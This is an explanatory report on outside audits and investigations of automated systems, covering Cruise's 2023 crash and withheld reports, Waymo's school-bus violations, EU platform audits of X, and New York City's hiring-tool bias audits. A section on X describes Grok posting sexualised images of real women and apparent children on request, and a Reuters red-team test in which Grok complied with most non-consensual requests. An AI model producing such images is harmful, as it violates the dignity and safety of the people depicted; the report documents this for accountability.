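Quinn Emanuel wrote the report for Cruise and two GM companies jointly. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote nothing about GM's. In the report, GM appears most visibly when it urges Cruise in November to be fully open. That may be accurate, but the parent company was paying for the report and escaped the scrutiny its subsidiary received.

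Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture from its work, so neither assessed a decision that Cruise's leaders made on the afternoon of 3 October. Engineers had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could fix the software, but Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event, and said it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet because it could have gone up to 100. The cars kept running without drivers for another three weeks. Quinn Emanuel recounts the decision in a paragraph but does not include it in its main findings.

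Cruise published the report on 25 January, partly because of an order from a CPUC judge. On 12 January the judge had told the company to attach it to a settlement proposal by the end of the month. Every page bore a notice of legal privilege, but independent experts could now use the report. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, based an analysis of the crash on it and noted that much of the lawyers' part is about who knew what and who told whom.

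### What the omission cost

The government fines were all for what Cruise had failed to report, and none was for the way the car drove.

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends the driverless permit | The car's behaviour after the collision, and Cruise's failure to disclose it |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars | The driving fault |
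| November and December 2023 | Vogt and other leaders leave; Cruise cuts 24% of its staff | The response to the crash, and the halt to its business |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty of $112,500 | Withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

The three payments total $2,112,500. Cruise paid for the injury itself through a private claim, which the woman settled for $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

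The DMV's suspension hurt Cruise more than any fine, and it is harder to classify because the order gave two grounds. It said that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge the risk. An intermediary told Cruise beforehand that DMV officials were angry because they didn't believe they had seen the whole video. This account is third-hand, but the timing supports it, because the suspension came eight days after DMV and highway patrol officials directly accused Cruise of misleading them. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

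Cruise accepted the law firm's conclusions and announced that nine people had left in December 2023, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams. The chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications had also left. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer.

The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld information from the commission. Cruise eventually agreed to the higher sum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Its permit to carry passengers remained suspended, according to NBC Bay Area. The commission rejected calls for an independent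 investigation, so the fullest public account of Cruise's conduct remained a report that Cruise and its owner had commissioned.

NHTSA used a consent order covering Cruise's reports on this crash and other incomplete reports. For at least two years, Cruise had to report its cars' mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and meet with the agency every quarter. The company maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

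Two months later, Cruise admitted to the crime of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company keeps its promises. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But Cruise's January statement had described that conclusion more narrowly, as one about the spoken briefings, and the prosecutors based their case on the written report. A company may also admit to a charge to end a prosecution, so the admission doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong.

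Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents. The critical report it paid for therefore helped the company somewhat, though Cruise had offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating.

Regulators fined Cruise over its crash reports partly because an omission is easier to prove than an unsafe design. The reporting rule required post-crash details that Cruise had left out, while no federal standard specified what a driverless car must do after it hits someone. Regulators also depend on these reports to find unsafe designs, so it makes sense to punish false ones heavily. The drawback is that a company whose car did the same thing might have paid no fine if it had reported the crash fully.

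### Two agencies with different jobs

NHTSA can demand data from manufacturers. If a preliminary evaluation suggests a defect, it can move to a fuller engineering analysis and ultimately order a recall. Most companies recall their vehicles before NHTSA orders them to, as Cruise did. For driverless cars, a recall often means a software update. If problems continue afterwards, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to examine whether the repair worked.

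Some critics want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate AI companies, but the NTSB cannot enforce safety rules. It investigates accidents, determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, which transport companies typically adopt, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). It often finds that several parties contributed to an accident. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

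A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits. The board's regulations apply it to reports that contain its analysis, but not to its separate factual reports. Its investigators can testify about what they saw but can't give an opinion on the cause. The statute doesn't stop NHTSA from ordering a recall after reading the same report.

The main argument for keeping the board's conclusions out of damages suits is that investigators need people to talk. An engineer who expects to hear those conclusions read out in court has a reason to say as little as possible. Manufacturers' specialists help the board with technical work, and their employers would dispute the wording of its reports if a jury might see them. Jurors might also treat an official finding as conclusive and neglect the rest of the evidence. Finally, a probable cause is not a legal judgement.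 The board can name a tired driver or a badly placed sign because fixing the problem would save lives, without deciding who should pay.

Cruise's conduct on the first night shows how worry about blame can distract from more urgent questions. At 1:22 a.m., before the company knew about the dragging, its head of government affairs wanted to show regulators a short clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". In the morning, his colleagues were still defending the company on that point, though the more important fact was that its car had moved again.

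The argument against keeping the conclusions out of court is that the people who were hurt lose the most authoritative analysis of what happened to them. They have to hire their own experts, and the company can usually afford more. Excluding the conclusions may also do little to encourage candour. Cruise's executives were worried about headlines and their expansion plans, and a rule of evidence would not have eased either concern. Cruise gave its fullest account after it had lost its permit and needed the regulators to trust it again.

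The case for the bar is weaker where an investigator works without a regulator. The NTSB can leave punishment to NHTSA, prosecutors and the courts, which gather their own evidence. If an industry had only an investigator that couldn't punish, a company could cooperate, accept the recommendations and carry on as before.

### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

The two agencies are now investigating some of the same events at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Waymo published its defence within days. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about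 14 mph.

That comparison starts when the child comes into view, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school. NHTSA's investigation covers this question because it is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones at drop-off and pick-up times.

The NTSB has focused on the sequence of events, using footage from a school's surveillance camera and from Waymo. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead.

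The school bus cases have gone on longer. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles.

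CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations between the update and 23 January 2026, the day the board announced its inquiry. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo had refused. The company said that none of the cars had hit anyone and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both, because people drive far more cars past far more buses.

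One of the board's early findings suggests that new software may not be enough. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. Its system then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. Because the mistake was the assistant's, a complete remedy would also have to cover how Waymo trains its remote staff and what they can see.

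NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public. Without that total, outsiders can't tell whether the cars now pass buses less often or whether schools started to report more cases once they knew to look. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

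If NHTSA decides the update was inadequate, it can press Waymo for another recall. The NTSB estimated in January that its own school bus investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so it would finish in early 2027.

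## X and Grok: yearly audits under EU platform law

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to pay for an outside audit every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas Cruise commissioned its one outside report after a crash. X, formerly Twitter, had been audited twice when people began using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images at the end of 2025. In the first audit, FTI Consulting criticised X's risk assessments. X set most of that criticism aside and hired a different auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion about the risk assessments.

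### What the law asks for

The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It put X on the list in April 2023. Every year, a platform on the list must:

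1. assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as illegal content, harm to children, gender-based violence and damage to elections, and consider how its algorithms, moderation, advertising, terms and use of data affect them (Article 34)
2. take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (Article 35)
3. pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act (Article 37)
4. answer the auditor's recommendations within a month, either by adopting them or by giving its reasons for refusing and any alternative measures (also Article 37)
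5. publish the risk assessment, the audit and its answer within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42).

A platform must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It can black out confidential passages in the public versions of its reports, but regulators get the full text.

The Act has some rules to protect auditors' independence. An auditor can't have done consulting work on the same matters for the platform in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years. The platform must give the auditor relevant data and answer its questions. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software, and can choose a different one the following year.

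For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion is the worst of these, so a single negative makes the whole audit negative. FTI Consulting gave X a negative conclusion for its weak protection of children and another for failing to break down its moderation accuracy figures by language. Either one alone would have made the overall opinion negative, so the list of conclusions is much more informative than the overall opinion.

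### The first auditor

FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, worked on the audit from March to August 2024. Its *Independent Audit* (2024) contains 72 numbered findings on subjects ranging from contact forms to crisis planning. Many are favourable, but in the findings on risk, FTI concluded that X's risk assessment was not rigorous enough and that its measures to reduce risk were ineffective. X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms might spread harm. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It treated this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also be a risk.

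X judged its safeguards by how much forbidden content users reported after its own systems had missed it. FTI wanted X to set a goal for each safeguard and test whether the safeguard met that goal. X's measure makes a safeguard look good if nobody reports anything, but people who seek out child abuse material have no reason to report it.

FTI noted that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect in some areas. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. FTI could not confirm that X had created or kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment.

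X finished its response to FTI's audit in September 2024, and both documents became public in late November. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes repairs to its contact pages and promises fuller transparency reports. X refused to make any changes on risk assessment and risk reduction. The Commission had been investigating X under the articles covering those two duties since December 2023, and X wrote that it would wait for the Commission's decision because it might conflict with the auditor's findings. More than two years later, the Commission had still not issued a decision on those articles.

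X gave a more substantial answer on children. FTI wanted strong age checks because X accepted whatever age a user typed in. X replied that minors were a very small share of its account holders and, correctly, that the Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But the point about personal data doesn't address FTI's other requests, which were for stricter filtering of what minors see and for more safety information.

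Two of the recommendations X refused look important in hindsight. FTI told it to include "all current platform elements" in its risk assessments, and to find ways of detecting and labelling generated or manipulated images. Neither would necessarily have stopped Grok from producing fake nude photographs. Labelling such images doesn't undo the harm, and FTI did not base its advice on a warning about sexual images. But assessing every element would at least have forced X to decide whether Grok counted as part of the platform.

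### The second auditor

X agreed terms with BDO, a large accountancy firm, in March 2025. According to Albert, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services that have published two rounds of audits. Albert believes X wanted a firm that it could expect to withhold its opinion. The timing and result fit that explanation, but changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do it periodically to protect the auditor's independence.

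BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO sorted 75 requirements into three groups:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Positive or positive with comments, after testing | 51 |
| No relevant event in the period, so BDO checked only that X had a process | 14 |
| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

The ten include all the core duties on systemic risk. BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", although its own rule requires at least one individual negative conclusion for an overall negative, and it had reached none. BDO said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps.

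X received an overall negative audit opinion in both years, for very different reasons. The 2024 opinion came with a long list of faults, while the 2025 opinion gave X nothing to fix. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), X repeats "not applicable" under the headings for planned measures and stresses that BDO attributed the missing conclusions to circumstances beyond X's control.

According to BDO's report, X decided what compliance meant. The report lists making interpretations and "developing benchmarks, as needed, to implement the Specified Requirements" among X's responsibilities, and X's managers say the same in a signed statement. Someone has to do this because the Act is vague. "Appropriate" protection for minors, for example, could mean a date-of-birth box or a passport check. But if the platform chooses the benchmark, the auditor may be measuring whether X did what it considered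 sufficient.

This may explain why the two firms reached opposite conclusions about children. FTI cited outside standards on age verification and found X's controls insufficient. BDO found that X automatically removed users under 13 and did not show personalised advertisements to those under 18, and concluded that X complied. Those checks would not catch a ten-year-old who entered a false date of birth, which was FTI's objection. X may have improved its controls between the audits, but it had declined FTI's advice on age checks, and the Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors only in July 2025, two weeks after BDO's audit period ended.

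| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a yearly risk assessment (34.1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Cover the factors the Act lists (34.2) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | No conclusion | Positive | No finding |
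| Protect minors (28.1) | Negative | Positive | No finding |
| Keep a searchable archive of advertisements (39.1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Breach |

BDO also gave a positive conclusion on the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which X joined in January 2025. BDO checked that X had policies and documented performance indicators, which an auditor can do without finding out how much hate speech stays online. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, five other platforms included the code's results in their audits, but X did not report on its individual commitments.

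BDO accepts responsibility for its work only to X. It wrote the report for X, the Commission and the Irish regulator, and says nobody else should use it. Accountants often include such terms to limit who can sue them, but the law requires X to publish the audit so that the public can scrutinise it.

### Why auditors withhold an opinion

BDO followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors that, in many cases, they should not reach a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it, because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO added that it could not design adequate tests because it lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons or the criteria behind its case.

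Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability. A firm could face legal claims or professional discipline if it clears a platform that the Commission fines soon afterward. In the first round, this caution led auditors to issue disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that the Act allows this. The Act lets auditors explain why they could not audit something, but someone else's investigation doesn't remove any evidence from the platform's offices. BDO had the same right to access X's data and staff on the ten provisions as on the other 65, and it judged those 65 without knowing the Commission's criteria. FTI reached a conclusion during an open case and addressed the risk of contradiction by briefly stating that its report did not prejudge any EU proceedings.

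The practice also removes independent scrutiny from only the areas where it would be most useful, because the Commission opens cases where it suspects a breach. Court appeals could prolong these gaps in scrutiny for years. Albert notes that the Commission had not formally objected to the practice.

On 5 December 2025, three months after BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was inaccessible and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). These breaches concern five of the ten provisions on which BDO had withheld a conclusion.

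FTI had accepted the advertising archive but commented that it was too difficult for an average user to search. The Commission treated a similar fault as a breach, the kind of contradiction auditors fear. FTI's mild conclusion was still more useful than no conclusion, because anyone could read about the search problem about a year before the fine.

Withheld opinions also distort statistics, because a fall in negative conclusions shows improvement only if auditors are still judging the same duties. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) found that the positive share of conclusions across platforms rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the firms that carry out these audits. Some of the change is probably real, since platforms did repair faults like X's broken contact pages. But X's two negative conclusions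 on risk disappeared without any repair, because BDO reached no conclusion where FTI had reached a negative one.

### The images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the company through which Elon Musk owned X. A user could reply to someone's photograph on X, tag Grok's account and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Requests surged on 31 December 2025 after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. In nine days Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

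The best-known figure for children, about 23,000 images, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in 11 days and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample stands for 230 in the total, so

101 × 230 ≈ 23,000.

With only 101 cases in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. The reviewers also had to judge age by appearance. Some accounts say "at least 23,000", but that figure is the middle of the range. Even 19,000 would be a very large number for a company that had classed the risk as low.

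AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that studies algorithms, had already collected more than 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and about 50,000 user requests. Just over half the images showed people in minimal clothing, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. Roughly 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That category includes 18-year-olds and differs from the campaign group's, so the two percentages can't be compared.

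Both groups studied images that people had requested, so their results show what was happening on X. Reuters ran something closer to a red-team exercise to test whether X's new restrictions worked. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to make the pictures sexual or humiliating. They often added that the person had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable. When they tried again in late January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Rival chatbots refused the same or very similar requests.

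The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that Grok had improved. With so few requests, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The evidence that the rate was high in both rounds is much stronger, and the reporters needed only photographs and an account to obtain it. They had no contract with X and no access to its staff, and X had no say over what they published.

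Reporters could show that the restrictions failed, but not why they failed or whether anyone at the company had predicted it. The answers are in internal records, which the auditors had a legal right to see.

### Risk reports without Grok

The law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk because the company had controls in place. The reports' sections on protecting minors mostly discuss how to check ages and keep children off the platform, but children without accounts are also at risk when other people post their photographs.

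One possible defence for X is that the Act regulates X, while Grok also exists as a separate app and website that the Commission has not put on its list. According to an analysis published by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, it is fairly clear that X had to limit the spread of such images on its own platform, wherever they came from. It is harder to say whether X's duties extend to the chatbot and the model behind it.

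Vergnolle examined how the companies and their products are connected and concluded that Grok has three variants, each of which belonged in the risk assessment because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The argument is strongest for the Grok account on X, which answered X users in public threads under X's own posts, and weaker for the separate app. If a platform can exclude an integrated product by saying it belongs to another company, it can keep its riskiest feature out of every assessment.

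The audit did not reveal this. X's *DSA Risk Assessment summary report* (2025) describes the company's third assessment as covering its "designated service" from July 2024 to June 2025. During those months, xAI gave Grok a new image generator, and X users became able to call on Grok by tagging it in a reply. BDO, whose audit covered most of the same period, recorded no changes to the systems and functions it audited. That may be accurate if Grok fell outside the audit, but then the audit had the same gap as X's own reports.

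A fuller risk report might not have prevented the harm. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot grew towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X, which rated child abuse material as low risk, might have rated Grok the same way. But it would have had to put that judgement in writing before the images appeared, and a regulator could then have asked what it was based on.

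### Two regulators, no decision yet

The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X first responded by putting the responsibility on users, referring reporters to a statement that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

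Nine months later, Ofcom announced that it had used its formal powers to gather extensive evidence about how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how moderators dealt with the reports. It had not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X did, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom could not investigate image creation in the separate Grok app because British law doesn't fully cover chatbots. But the chatbot's developer, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the app after Ofcom approached it.

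The investigation has already shown that a regulator can find problems a yearly audit may miss. Ofcom discovered that accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography that X was supposed to block in certain circumstances, and X then changed the service. Ofcom has also had X report every three months on how fast it reviews suspected hate and terrorist content, and Ofcom plans to check those figures against its own tests. X met its speed targets in the first report, but a post reviewed within 24 hours can still be wrongly left up, and Ofcom remained concerned about whether X was taking illegal posts down.

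The Commission opened its own Grok case on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching the features. The second question may be the easiest to settle, because a missing assessment is simpler to prove than an inadequate safeguard. Cruise was similarly fined for incomplete reports rather than bad driving. Ofcom has taken a similar approach to Meta, opening an investigation in October 2026 into whether it adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launch.

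Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had not announced any preliminary findings against X over Grok. But it has shown that it can act on systemic risk. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. TikTok's first auditor had withheld an opinion on those risk duties, so the Commission reached its preliminary findings without an auditor's opinion on them.

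American politics may be slowing the X case. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in September, in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, that the US Justice Department had asked to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine. The Commission says it has a solid case. Vergnolle argues that if the EU can't enforce its rules on child abuse images, which are almost indisputably illegal, it has little chance with disinformation or addictive design. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle asks why lawmakers are adding rules before enforcing the ones they had.

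The Commission's secrecy makes it harder to judge whether audits contribute to its decisions. It did not publish its decision to fine X, and the public got the text from a committee of the US House of Representatives in January 2026. According to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026), the Commission had requested X's internal documents and relied on several packages of evidence from civil society groups. These groups, which have no legal powers, therefore clearly influenced the first fine.

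According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, a journalist asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk report. The Commission refused to consider releasing it, partly because this might undermine an independent audit, and the European Ombudswoman criticised its handling of the request. The Act created these audits to open platforms to scrutiny, but in this case the Commission used one as a reason to withhold a document.

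### The third round

The next audits, covering the year in which Grok produced the images, were due to be published by about the end of November 2026. X does not appear to have published one by 3 December, when Vergnolle still counted three risk reports. That doesn't prove X is late, because the three-month deadline runs from the day a platform receives its audit, and outsiders don't know that date until the report comes out.

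When the audit appears, it may contain little about Grok. If the auditor follows the industry's guidance again, it will cite the Commission's investigation as its reason for reaching no conclusion. The Commission could prevent this by telling auditors that an open case doesn't excuse them from judging the evidence they have. It could also say which connected products a platform must include, as Vergnolle recommends. With either step, platforms would still hire their own auditors, but they would gain less by shopping around.

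The Commission has already imposed a tougher audit on X in one area. After the fine, X drew up a plan to improve its advertising archive and give researchers access to public data. An external auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act*. Here, X can't decline a recommendation by giving reasons, as it did in 2024.

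The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, still considered the plan's audit measures insufficient, as CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* reports. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 15 July 2026 and gave X six months to implement it, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The plan does not cover Grok.

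## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires much less of an auditor than the EU does. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor calculate how often the software favours people of each sex and race, and must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and in December 2025 state auditors called that enforcement "ineffective".

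### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people, if it "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that word in its rules. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement.

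The law applies to every stage of hiring and promotion, including the first screening of applications, for jobs linked to an office in the city. It doesn't apply to software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, according to DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It also doesn't cover decisions about pay or dismissal.

An employer with a tool that counts must:

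1. have an independent auditor check it for bias, and stop using it if the last audit is more than a year old
2. publish a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group
3. tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

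The employer can give notice in the job advert, by email, or in a general statement on its careers page. The notice must explain how to ask for a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. The law firm DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department's guidance does not include such a broad right, and a candidate who simply dislikes the software may have to apply to another employer.

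The auditor can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, and can't have helped develop or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors, and the companies being audited pay them, as under the EU's platform law. Most employers lease their tools, but they are responsible for the audit, not the vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use.

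Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. For one violation that lasts a whole year, the most an employer could owe is

365 × $1,500 = $547,500.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main calculation has two steps. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the employer moves on to the next stage, which may be an interview and not a job. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women go through, the women's impact ratio is

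0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

American employment lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.80. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below this "four-fifths" mark as a sign of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is below the mark, since 48 of them would have had to go through to reach it. But the mark is a rule of thumb for deciding when to look more closely, and a ratio above or below it doesn't settle whether an employer discriminated.

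Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.20 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination, which the department's guidance tells employers to consult.

The ratio also ignores the number of applicants. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.67, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.83, which clears the mark. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, and 1,000 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. The department has not set a test of statistical significance.

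The law does require ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal bias that the separate figures hide. Suppose a tool produces these results:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

By sex alone or race alone, every ratio is a perfect 1.0. For white women and Black men, it is 0.60.

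Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense for a small employer, because a rate based on five people is unreliable. But in a pool of 10,000 applicants, the rule also lets an auditor leave out a group of 199, which is large enough to measure. In the audits the Cornell team collected, auditors used this rule to leave out 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

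### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations don't measure how well a tool finds suitable workers. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. The calculations also leave out much of what a court would need to know, because American law can allow an employer to keep a test with a disparate impact if the test is relevant to the job. Without evidence of accuracy, a ratio of 0.70 isn't enough to tell whether the employer has that defence.

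The audit doesn't cover age or disability either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, alleged that software used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected older applicants. The company paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023. Such software could still have had healthy ratios for sex and race.

Even for the groups it covers, the published ratio may reflect other employers' hiring. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, even if they are hiring for different jobs, and each can rely on the joint result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. A bank recruiting analysts could therefore publish a ratio that comes mostly from a retailer recruiting shop assistants. If the tool favoured men for one job and women for the other, the two biases could cancel out in the pooled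 figure.

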